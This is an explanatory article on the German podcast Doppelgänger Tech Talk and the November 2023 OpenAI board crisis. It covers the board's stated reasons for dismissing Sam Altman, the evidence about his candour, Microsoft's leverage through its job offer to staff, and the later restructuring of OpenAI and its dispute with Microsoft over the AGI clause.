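# Doppelgänger Tech Talk on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

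## The podcast, its episodes on the crisis, and the five days at OpenAI

Doppelgänger Tech Talk is a German-language podcast about technology companies, hosted by Philipp Glöckler and Philipp Klöckner, whom listeners know as Pip. In November 2023 they covered the crisis at OpenAI, the San Francisco organisation behind ChatGPT. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed within five days to take him back. Commentators had to decide why the board had acted, whether its concern for safety was sincere, and how far Microsoft was responsible for the outcome.

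The show comes out twice a week, and episodes usually last one to two hours. In *Doppelgänger*, their own description of the podcast, Glöckler and Klöckner claim more than 50,000 listeners and promise analysis of business models, strategy and the effect of new trends on society. Their topics include the large American technology companies, antitrust law, shares, marketing and crypto, and they ask listeners to read a disclaimer before buying any stock without doing their own analysis. In *TechBro Propaganda Network? (TPBN)*, Klöckner, writing as pipnet, also puts the audience at around 50,000 downloads. Both figures come from the hosts, but they are plausible given that the show ranked around tenth among business podcasts in Germany on both Apple Podcasts and Spotify in late July 2025.

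Glöckler co-founded Avocadostore, an online marketplace for sustainable products, in 2009 and the podcast marketplace Lollipod in 2022, according to a speaker's profile headed *Co-Founder Lollipod.de*. Klöckner comes from online marketing and investing. He was a product manager and then chief marketing officer at the price-comparison site Idealo, and advised the Berlin start-up builder Rocket Internet on search strategy. The marketing conference OMKB also lists him as an angel investor and a member of the supervisory board of HomeToGo, a holiday-rental company. He advises private equity and venture capital firms, and by OMKB's count has worked with more than 100 start-ups and growth companies over 15 years. Neither profile mentions work in AI research or in running a charity, both of which are relevant to a crisis that centred on a charity's board and its fears about AI.

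### The record of the episodes

No episode notes or transcripts have been found for the weeks of the crisis. My Podcast Data's *Doppelgänger Tech Talk* listing has notes for episodes #278 to #284, from 25 August to 15 September 2023, but then skips to #374 in July 2024. The November episodes' numbers, titles, chapters and linked reports are therefore missing, as are the hosts' words, but this doesn't mean that the hosts ignored the story. Transcripts may still exist, since the *Doppelgänger* page on Rephonic, another podcast directory, advertises full transcripts of the show.

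The hosts publish notes with each episode, consisting of a short summary, chapter titles with times, and links to the reports they discuss. The notes to #280, from 1 September 2023, are typical. The chapter on OpenAI starts at 48:30 and the next one, on Google, at 50:45. The summary has one short sentence on OpenAI, to the effect that its revenue is good, and the link goes to the technology publication The Information. These notes show that eleven weeks before Altman's firing, the hosts spent a little over two minutes on OpenAI as a business with sales, after a much longer discussion of a plan to take FC Barcelona's media arm public. They don't show what either host thought of Altman or whether the hosts mentioned the board.

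The hosts were interested in boardroom fights. Episode #283, on 12 September, has a chapter of nearly seven minutes on Flexport, a freight company whose founder had just returned and pushed out its chief executive, who had come from Amazon. The episode's title includes the word "coup", but the chapter title shows only that the subject came up. Later notes sometimes contain more opinion. In a summary from April 2026, Glöckler and Klöckner describe Tesla's promises about self-driving on its older hardware as a lie to buyers, though the text doesn't attribute that view to one host or the other. A transcript that identified the speakers would settle what each of them said.

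The dates of the missing episodes are easier to estimate. Six of the seven episodes from August and September 2023 came out on a Tuesday or a Friday, and the seventh on a Wednesday. If the hosts kept to that schedule, the relevant episodes appeared on 21, 24 and 28 November and 1 December. This is only an inference, and they may have added a special episode or skipped a slot. The dates matter because the facts changed so quickly that a remark from Monday 20 November should be read differently from the same remark a week later.

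### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations couldn't pay for the computing power this took, so in 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Anything above the cap belonged to the charity.

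The directors of the charity, the nonprofit board, controlled the whole organisation and could dismiss its chief executive. Their duty was to the mission, and investors had no vote on who sat there. This is the part most likely to surprise someone who follows listed companies. Shareholders who dislike a board's decision can ordinarily try to replace the board, whereas OpenAI's investors, Microsoft among them, had no such right, however much money they had at stake. (OpenAI replaced the capped-profit arrangement in October 2025.)

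On the morning of 17 November 2023 the board had six members. Three of them worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the president, who also chaired the board
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist

The other three were outsiders:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University

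Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and in which the risks of AI are a major concern. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. This cut the board from nine directors to six and lowered the votes needed for a majority from five to four. The three outsiders had four votes once Sutskever joined them.

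### From the firing to the return

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November, around midday in San Francisco and well into the evening in Germany. Its statement said he had been "not consistently candid" with the directors (the candour rationale) but, as the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out, gave no example. Many people outside OpenAI therefore turned to another explanation, that the board feared OpenAI was developing or releasing AI unsafely (the safety rationale). The board also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

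Murati pressed for Altman's return during her two days in the post. Talks over the weekend failed, and on Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear also challenged the board, threatening to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

Three reversals took place on Monday 20 November, all public by that evening in Germany. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. OpenAI's staff began signing an open letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and Brockman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who was still on the board himself. Fortune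 (2023) reported that day that Nadella and Shear both insisted their companies' partnership was solid, and judged that Microsoft clearly held the power.

An episode for Tuesday 21 November would most likely have covered the story when Altman was apparently on his way to Microsoft and OpenAI risked losing nearly all its staff. Predictions of OpenAI's collapse in such an episode would not have been foolish. On 26 November, Hendrix (2023) recalled in *The Saga at OpenAI* that the organisation really had seemed close to collapse for a couple of days.

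Late that Tuesday in San Francisco, Wednesday morning in Germany, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive, "a mere five days" after his dismissal, according to The New York Times' *(Yet Another) Emergency Pod*. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without regaining their board seats.

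By Friday 24 November, the hosts could have known who had won, but not much more about why the fight had started. Two days later, Hendrix still described the board's reason as unclear. On Monday 27 November, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that almost the same staff were at work as on 17 November, and that the conventional wisdom was that the old board had overplayed its hand. It also warned that the new directors and a promised investigation could still threaten Altman.

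OpenAI completed the formal handover on 29 November, in time for an episode on 1 December. Murati returned as chief technology officer, and Microsoft received a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. The investigation ended in March 2024, and Altman then rejoined the board along with three new directors.

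## Why the board acted: safety, honesty or a struggle for power

No notes or transcripts of the November 2023 episodes were available, so it is unknown whether Glöckler or Klöckner thought a charity's directors should control a company like OpenAI, considered these directors competent, or believed the board acted out of concern for safety. The two may have disagreed with each other, or changed their minds when Altman came back.

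The nearest evidence dates from more than two years later and comes from Klöckner alone. In spring 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a technology talk show that broadcasts for three hours a day, for more than $100 million. Klöckner wrote in his newsletter, pipnet, that OpenAI seemed to want "control of the narrative" about AI. He doubted this would work, because people had valued TBPN for its independence and nobody would want to watch "Sam Altman's corporate propaganda" at that length. His distrust of OpenAI's messaging in 2026 is weak evidence of his view in 2023, since someone can think Altman spins the news and still think the directors were wrong to fire him.

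The hosts, Glöckler and Klöckner, also followed *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accuses Altman of betraying its charitable purpose. In the notes to their episode of 29 April 2026, they list a chapter of nearly seven minutes that covers the trial and a report on Musk's use of SpaceX's money, and they mention that Musk was promoting a New Yorker article. In the notes three days later, they highlight Musk's admission that his own AI company had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. They do not mention the 2023 board in either set of notes.

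Within days of the firing, other commentators had three main explanations to choose from. Later evidence supports some of them much more strongly than others.

### A dispute over safety

On this account, the directors saw a chief executive releasing products faster than anyone could establish that they were safe, and did the job the charity had given them. Fortune placed Altman in the "faster" camp and Sutskever in the "slower and safer" one, and also mentioned Altman's secretive plan for an AI chip venture. In *20th November 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) recommended an article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, and thought their reporting strongly supported the theory of a deep split over whether to get to market quickly or proceed with caution.

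Even if there was such a split, it may not have been the reason for the firing. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, denied the connection shortly after he was appointed: "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

Shear had no part in the decision, and his threat to resign over the lack of evidence suggests that he hadn't seen a full case against Altman. He also had nervous staff and customers to reassure. But he had himself called for AI development to slow down sharply, so he had no obvious reason to play down a safety motive. His statement rules out a quarrel over a particular model or release, but not a general worry about whether the directors could oversee Altman at all.

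An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale reached a similar result after interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The new board had commissioned the review and OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers distinguished safety concerns from a loss of trust. Still, Shear, whom the old board appointed, and WilmerHale, which the new board chose, agree on this point. Anyone who told listeners that the directors had fired Altman to stop a dangerous model was probably wrong.

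### A loss of trust in Altman

The board's own statement pointed to trust from the start. Most reports quoted only the phrase about candour, but the sentence, as TechPowerUp reproduced it, also said that Altman's lack of candour was hindering the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities".

That second half matters because the outside directors learned about a new model, its tests and its risks mostly from executives, above all from Altman. If he gave them a false picture, they couldn't judge whether a product was safe, and they might not know there was anything to judge. When Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, took his worries to a director, he found that the director hadn't tried the model. On this view, dishonesty is a safety problem even when nobody is arguing about a particular product.

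Toner made this case publicly in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied by citing the review's finding that product safety wasn't the reason the board acted. This doesn't really answer Toner's complaint, which was that Altman had misinformed the directors, sometimes about safety.

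Toner was a party to the fight, so her word alone wouldn't settle much. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a biography of Altman in 2025, supplied incidents that are more specific and easier to check:

- In late 2022 Altman told the directors that a joint safety board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft, had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one.
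- In 2023 Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before the safety board. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he said he didn't know where Altman had got that idea.

The directors saw these as part of a pattern, though an honest mistake could explain either one. In Metacast's *OpenAI Part 5*, a transcript from Bloomberg's podcast series on the company, the presenter says board members saw Altman as "deceptive and manipulative". The podcast network TWiT, writing up an interview with Hagey, refers to "evidence of duplicity that led to his firing", although Hagey found Altman great fun to talk to and thought his real gift was for raising money.

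Much of the evidence for the pattern came from Sutskever. In autumn 2023 he compiled a 52-page memo about Altman for the three outside directors, consisting largely of screenshots, and a separate one about Brockman. The memo about Altman opened by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that he had sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He didn't show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

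The deposition also exposed a weakness in the case, because most of the screenshots came from Murati and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He told the lawyers he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. After the firing, Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. That is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that Altman was unfit, though by then they were also trying to keep the company from collapsing.

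WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding concerns how serious the conduct was and doesn't clear Altman of misleading the board. Questions about his honesty have continued after the crisis. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, a 2026 Decoder interview about his New Yorker profile of Altman, the reporter Ronan Farrow gives his impression that people had become much more willing to discuss the subject openly.

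This explanation has the best support of the three. It fits the board's first statement, Shear's denial, the review and Sutskever's testimony, and it also explains why people who cared about safety would mind so much.

### A fight for control

The cynical explanation is that both sides wanted control of the board, and the directors only claimed to be acting on principle when they fired Altman. It is based on the fact that Altman had recently tried to remove one of them.

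In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with the restraint of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Altman complained that the paper damaged the company and wanted her off the board. According to Gwern's summary of the reporting in *November 2023 News* (2023), executives told Sutskever that the paper wasn't the real reason for wanting her out, and that the aim was to increase OpenAI's "independence" from effective altruism.

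This was urgent because without Toner, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats. The directors had been unable to agree on anyone to fill the empty seats, and a majority of three could have chosen the new members. Altman seems to have counted on Sutskever, but Sutskever sided with the outsiders, and the four of them voted to remove Altman before he could change the board's makeup. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

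So there was a power struggle, which explains the timing well but the motive less well. If Sutskever had wanted Altman out for a year, the attack on Toner can't have been what turned him against Altman. The attack was also part of the complaint about honesty. Toner and Hagey both say that Altman misrepresented other directors' views to push Toner out. In Hagey's account, he led Sutskever to believe that McCauley wanted Toner gone, which McCauley had never said. Altman conceded in March 2024 that he should have handled his dispute with a former director with "more grace and care".

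Some people suspected that D'Angelo and Sutskever had acted out of self-interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran a chatbot service called Poe, and eleven days before the firing OpenAI had announced customised chatbots that would compete with it. Altman had also promoted a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, to a role that overlapped with Sutskever's. These are fair reasons to look harder at the two men, but no evidence has emerged that D'Angelo voted to protect Poe, and he was the only member of the old board whom both sides accepted on the new one. OpenAI's employees had a financial interest too, because they were weeks away from selling shares at a valuation of $86 billion and Altman's departure put the sale at risk. Their letter shows that they wanted him back, but it's poor evidence that he had been honest with the directors.

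Others blamed effective altruism. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023), a column published on the Monday after the firing, compared the affair to the collapse a year earlier of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, FTX. The comparison is loose. FTX failed because its founder stole customers' money, and nobody accused OpenAI's directors of anything similar. Also, only two of the four people who voted to remove Altman had ties to the movement.

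### The charity's power and how the directors used it

Someone can accept the directors' reasons and still object that the directors should never have held this power, or that they used it badly. These objections are different but easy to confuse.

Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* explained why the founders chose to make OpenAI a charity in 2015. They had considered a government project but saw no feasible way to start one. They had also considered an ordinary start-up backed by venture capital, but didn't want a single for-profit company to hold a technology as powerful as the one they hoped to build. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* described the firing as "inexplicable" by the standards of a normal start-up but less so for a charity with a mission to protect. According to Metacast, Altman himself always stressed how important it was that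 the board could fire him, including at a meeting with employees in 2019.

The case against the directors' competence is stronger, and even their sympathisers accepted much of it. Platformer thought the board had "botched its role badly". Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, was kinder about the decision but not about how the board worked. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

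Toner argues that the directors had to move in secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. That may well be true, and it explains why they gave no warning on the Friday, but not why they still kept Sutskever's 52 pages to themselves in the days that followed, when Altman already knew and hundreds of employees were asking for a reason.

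## Microsoft's part in the firing and the return

Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on its board. While hundreds of OpenAI employees waited to learn why Altman had been fired, Microsoft offered them jobs. That offer probably did more than any other single act to bring him back.

Glöckler and Klöckner's November 2023 coverage is missing, including whatever they said about Microsoft's part, its shares and its dependence on OpenAI. They did follow the company, though. In the My Podcast Data listing, the episode of 5 September 2023 has a chapter of about seven and a half minutes on Microsoft's decision to sell Teams separately from Office. Microsoft had just announced the change for Europe under pressure from antitrust regulators.

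### What Microsoft's money had bought

In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI heavily discounted cloud computing, according to *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*, a Financial Times report on the Microsoft chief executive's 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. By 2018 the bills had grown too large for Microsoft to treat as a marketing expense. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and another $10 billion in 2023. Fortune (2023) wrote the day after the firing that the 2023 deal had made Altman the face of AI and instantly upstaged Google.

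Semafor reported on 18 November that OpenAI had received only a fraction of that $10 billion when the board acted, and that a large part was due in instalments as computing capacity on Microsoft's cloud. Another German podcast linked to the report in its notes on the firing, which are listed on Podchaser.

The form of the investment matters because a company with $10 billion in the bank can withstand a dispute with its investor for a while, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's data centres every day to run ChatGPT and train new models. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, so it could keep serving its customers if OpenAI collapsed. Nadella made this point in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher during the crisis, when he said of OpenAI, "we are below them, above them and around them".

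Microsoft had no say in who ran OpenAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported Nadella's testimony that he had no advance knowledge of the firing and thought a director should have contacted him first. Microsoft's shares fell about 1.7% on the Friday of the firing, cutting its market value by roughly $47 billion, more than three times its total commitment to OpenAI. They rose about 2% on Monday, to a record close, after Nadella announced that he was hiring Altman.

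### How the job offer worked as leverage

Over the weekend, the investors Thrive Capital, Tiger Global, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital backed Altman, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching*, and many employees had already threatened to quit. The board still refused Altman's demand for new directors and a new governance structure, and chose Shear instead. Nadella posted his offer late that Sunday night.

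Without the offer, an employee who wanted Altman back but had no other job lined up had a reason to wait and see what others did. Resigning meant giving up a salary and possibly a share in a planned sale of up to $1 billion of employee stock, which Thrive was to lead. If only 50 people left, the board could replace them, and they would have given all this up for nothing.

Microsoft removed most of the risk of signing. The staff letter said Microsoft had assured the signatories that it had jobs for all OpenAI employees, and on Tuesday its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match their pay. Each new signature also made it safer for the next person to sign, and more than 90% of the staff eventually did.

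Nadella acknowledged in court that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). That was more than double Microsoft's total commitment to OpenAI. Split evenly among about 770 employees, it would come to nearly $38 million each, though an even split was never likely.

The nonprofit board could in theory have let the staff leave. The staff letter accused the directors of telling executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". If OpenAI's collapse had meant that work on its models stopped, a director worried about safety might have accepted it. But Microsoft had the computers and the licence, and was about to get the staff. The work would have continued inside a listed company with no charity above it, under the chief executive the directors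 had just dismissed. By the directors' own standards, that was arguably worse than Altman's return to OpenAI.

The independent directors discussed a merger with Anthropic as another option. Sutskever told the court he was "not excited" about the idea, according to the Financial Times. The merger didn't happen, so the board had to choose between bringing Altman back and losing almost all of the company's employees.

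The threat may have been partly a bluff. Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to a job at Microsoft, and some of the signatories would surely have gone to other laboratories or started their own companies. But the directors couldn't safely assume that enough would stay at OpenAI. Four months later, Microsoft showed that it could absorb an AI company this way when it hired two co-founders of the start-up Inflection and most of its staff, and paid to license its models.

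### Did Microsoft decide the outcome?

Many commentators at the time thought Microsoft had gained from the crisis. The notes to Sharp Tech's *(Preview) Altman Returns to OpenAI, Governments and the AI Ecosystem* (2023), an American podcast episode from 27 November, link to a Bloomberg story that called Altman's return a "Chaotic Win for Microsoft" and to an article in the newsletter Stratechery headlined "OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain". Altman gave Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, some of the credit for his return. In the post announcing it, which OMKB reproduced, he said joining Microsoft had clearly been the best path on Sunday evening, and that he was now going back "with the new board and w satya's support".

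The other reading is that Microsoft was badly exposed and spent the weekend trying to limit its losses. The strongest evidence is what Nadella wrote before the crisis, when he had no reason to play down Microsoft's power. In 2022, as Microsoft prepared its $10 billion investment, he emailed his executives, "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft." He meant the 1980s deal in which IBM paid Microsoft, then a small supplier, to provide an operating system for its personal computers. Microsoft later overtook IBM. A few months after the email, he complained to his finance chief, Amy Hood, that Microsoft was a "very thin layer on top of Nvidia" and that OpenAI had all the intellectual property. He wrote that spending so much without "control of destiny" made no sense.

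These emails are hard to reconcile with what Nadella told Swisher. The 2023 deal may have improved Microsoft's rights, and he also had customers to reassure during the crisis. But Microsoft needed more than a licence to existing models. It needed the researchers to build the next one, and they could have gone to a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," said Nadella, who testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

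Nadella's testimony of 11 May 2026 calls for some caution because Musk had also sued Microsoft, for aiding and abetting OpenAI's alleged breach of its charitable trust, which gave Nadella a reason to play down his role. He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. But according to The American Bazaar, he also described himself as having to be the adult in the room and restore OpenAI to working order by helping Altman return. Both statements can be true, since Nadella had offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff and so didn't need to demand anything from the board.

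He was more candid about his motives, saying that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft". He told the jury that the directors never gave him a specific reason for the firing, guessed that "jealousies" might have been involved, and called the episode "amateur city". Yet he agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive. He had therefore backed Altman without knowing whether the board's complaint was justified. That makes sense for an investor trying to keep a supplier running, but it means that Microsoft's support is not evidence that Altman had been honest with the directors.

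A week later, the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit, Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict doesn't establish how much Nadella had to do with Altman's return.

The settlement of November 2023 is a better test of whether Microsoft could dictate terms. If it could, it would probably have taken a vote on the board, but it didn't get one, as the analyst Patrick Moorhead noted in Futurum Group's *Open AI Debacle Resolved?*. The charity kept control, none of the three initial directors came from Microsoft, and Platformer called the result a "barely modified status quo". Microsoft received a board observer instead of a vote, which might have given it warning of another decision like Altman's dismissal.

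Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. By then, competition authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership, so the seat that gave Microsoft information had also become a liability. Apple had been expected to take a similar seat but never did. Futurum Group's *Apple & Microsoft Leave OpenAI Board* discusses Microsoft's decision.

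A company can have influence without a formal board seat. Lawyers showed the jury texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors for OpenAI. Investors in a charity's subsidiary aren't usually consulted on who should oversee it, although being consulted is not the same as choosing. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which began looking into the partnership within weeks of Altman's return, made a similar distinction in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to acquire control.

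Microsoft couldn't prevent the firing and didn't write the settlement, but it seems to have made keeping Altman out far more damaging than taking him back. It couldn't have done this without OpenAI's staff. If they had been content to work for Shear, Nadella would have hired two executives and perhaps a few dozen researchers, and the old board might have stayed in place.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

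The old nonprofit board also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, as Marketing AI Institute pointed out. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point, so by declaring it reached, the board could, on paper, shut OpenAI's largest investor out of everything the company built afterwards. This was a distant prospect in 2023, but it gave Microsoft another reason to care who the directors were.

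The clause became a subject of dispute in 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a more conventional one, and some promised investment depended on the change. It needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's technology even after artificial general intelligence was reached. The definition of artificial general intelligence was also contentious. The Information had reported in December 2024 that the companies had tied it to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had considered accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour.

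Glöckler and Klöckner discussed this dispute in episode #470, in mid-2025. Their opinions in that episode are not known, so it is unclear whether they had changed their minds about Microsoft since 2023. OpenAI's finances had become a bigger topic on the show. In July 2024 the hosts discussed its losses for nearly 18 minutes, compared with two minutes on its revenue in September 2023.

OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter in October 2025, when the capped-profit company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth around $135 billion. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so Microsoft's slightly larger stake didn't give it control.

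Under the agreement, OpenAI's board could also no longer decide alone whether the company had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI was achieved, including any models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed an AGI claim or in 2030, whichever came first.

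In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, though OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also became free to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners, which brought it closer to the self-sufficiency Nadella had wanted in 2022.

The two companies have continued to loosen their ties. In late April 2026, just before the Musk trial began, Microsoft accepted a further cut in its exclusive rights, according to the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker in The Tech Report's *Musk vs Altman* (2026). By the time Nadella testified two weeks later, Microsoft's stake was worth just over $200 billion, about 15 times what it had invested. When Musk's lawyer suggested that the investment had worked out very well, Nadella replied that Microsoft had been the only one to take the risk.
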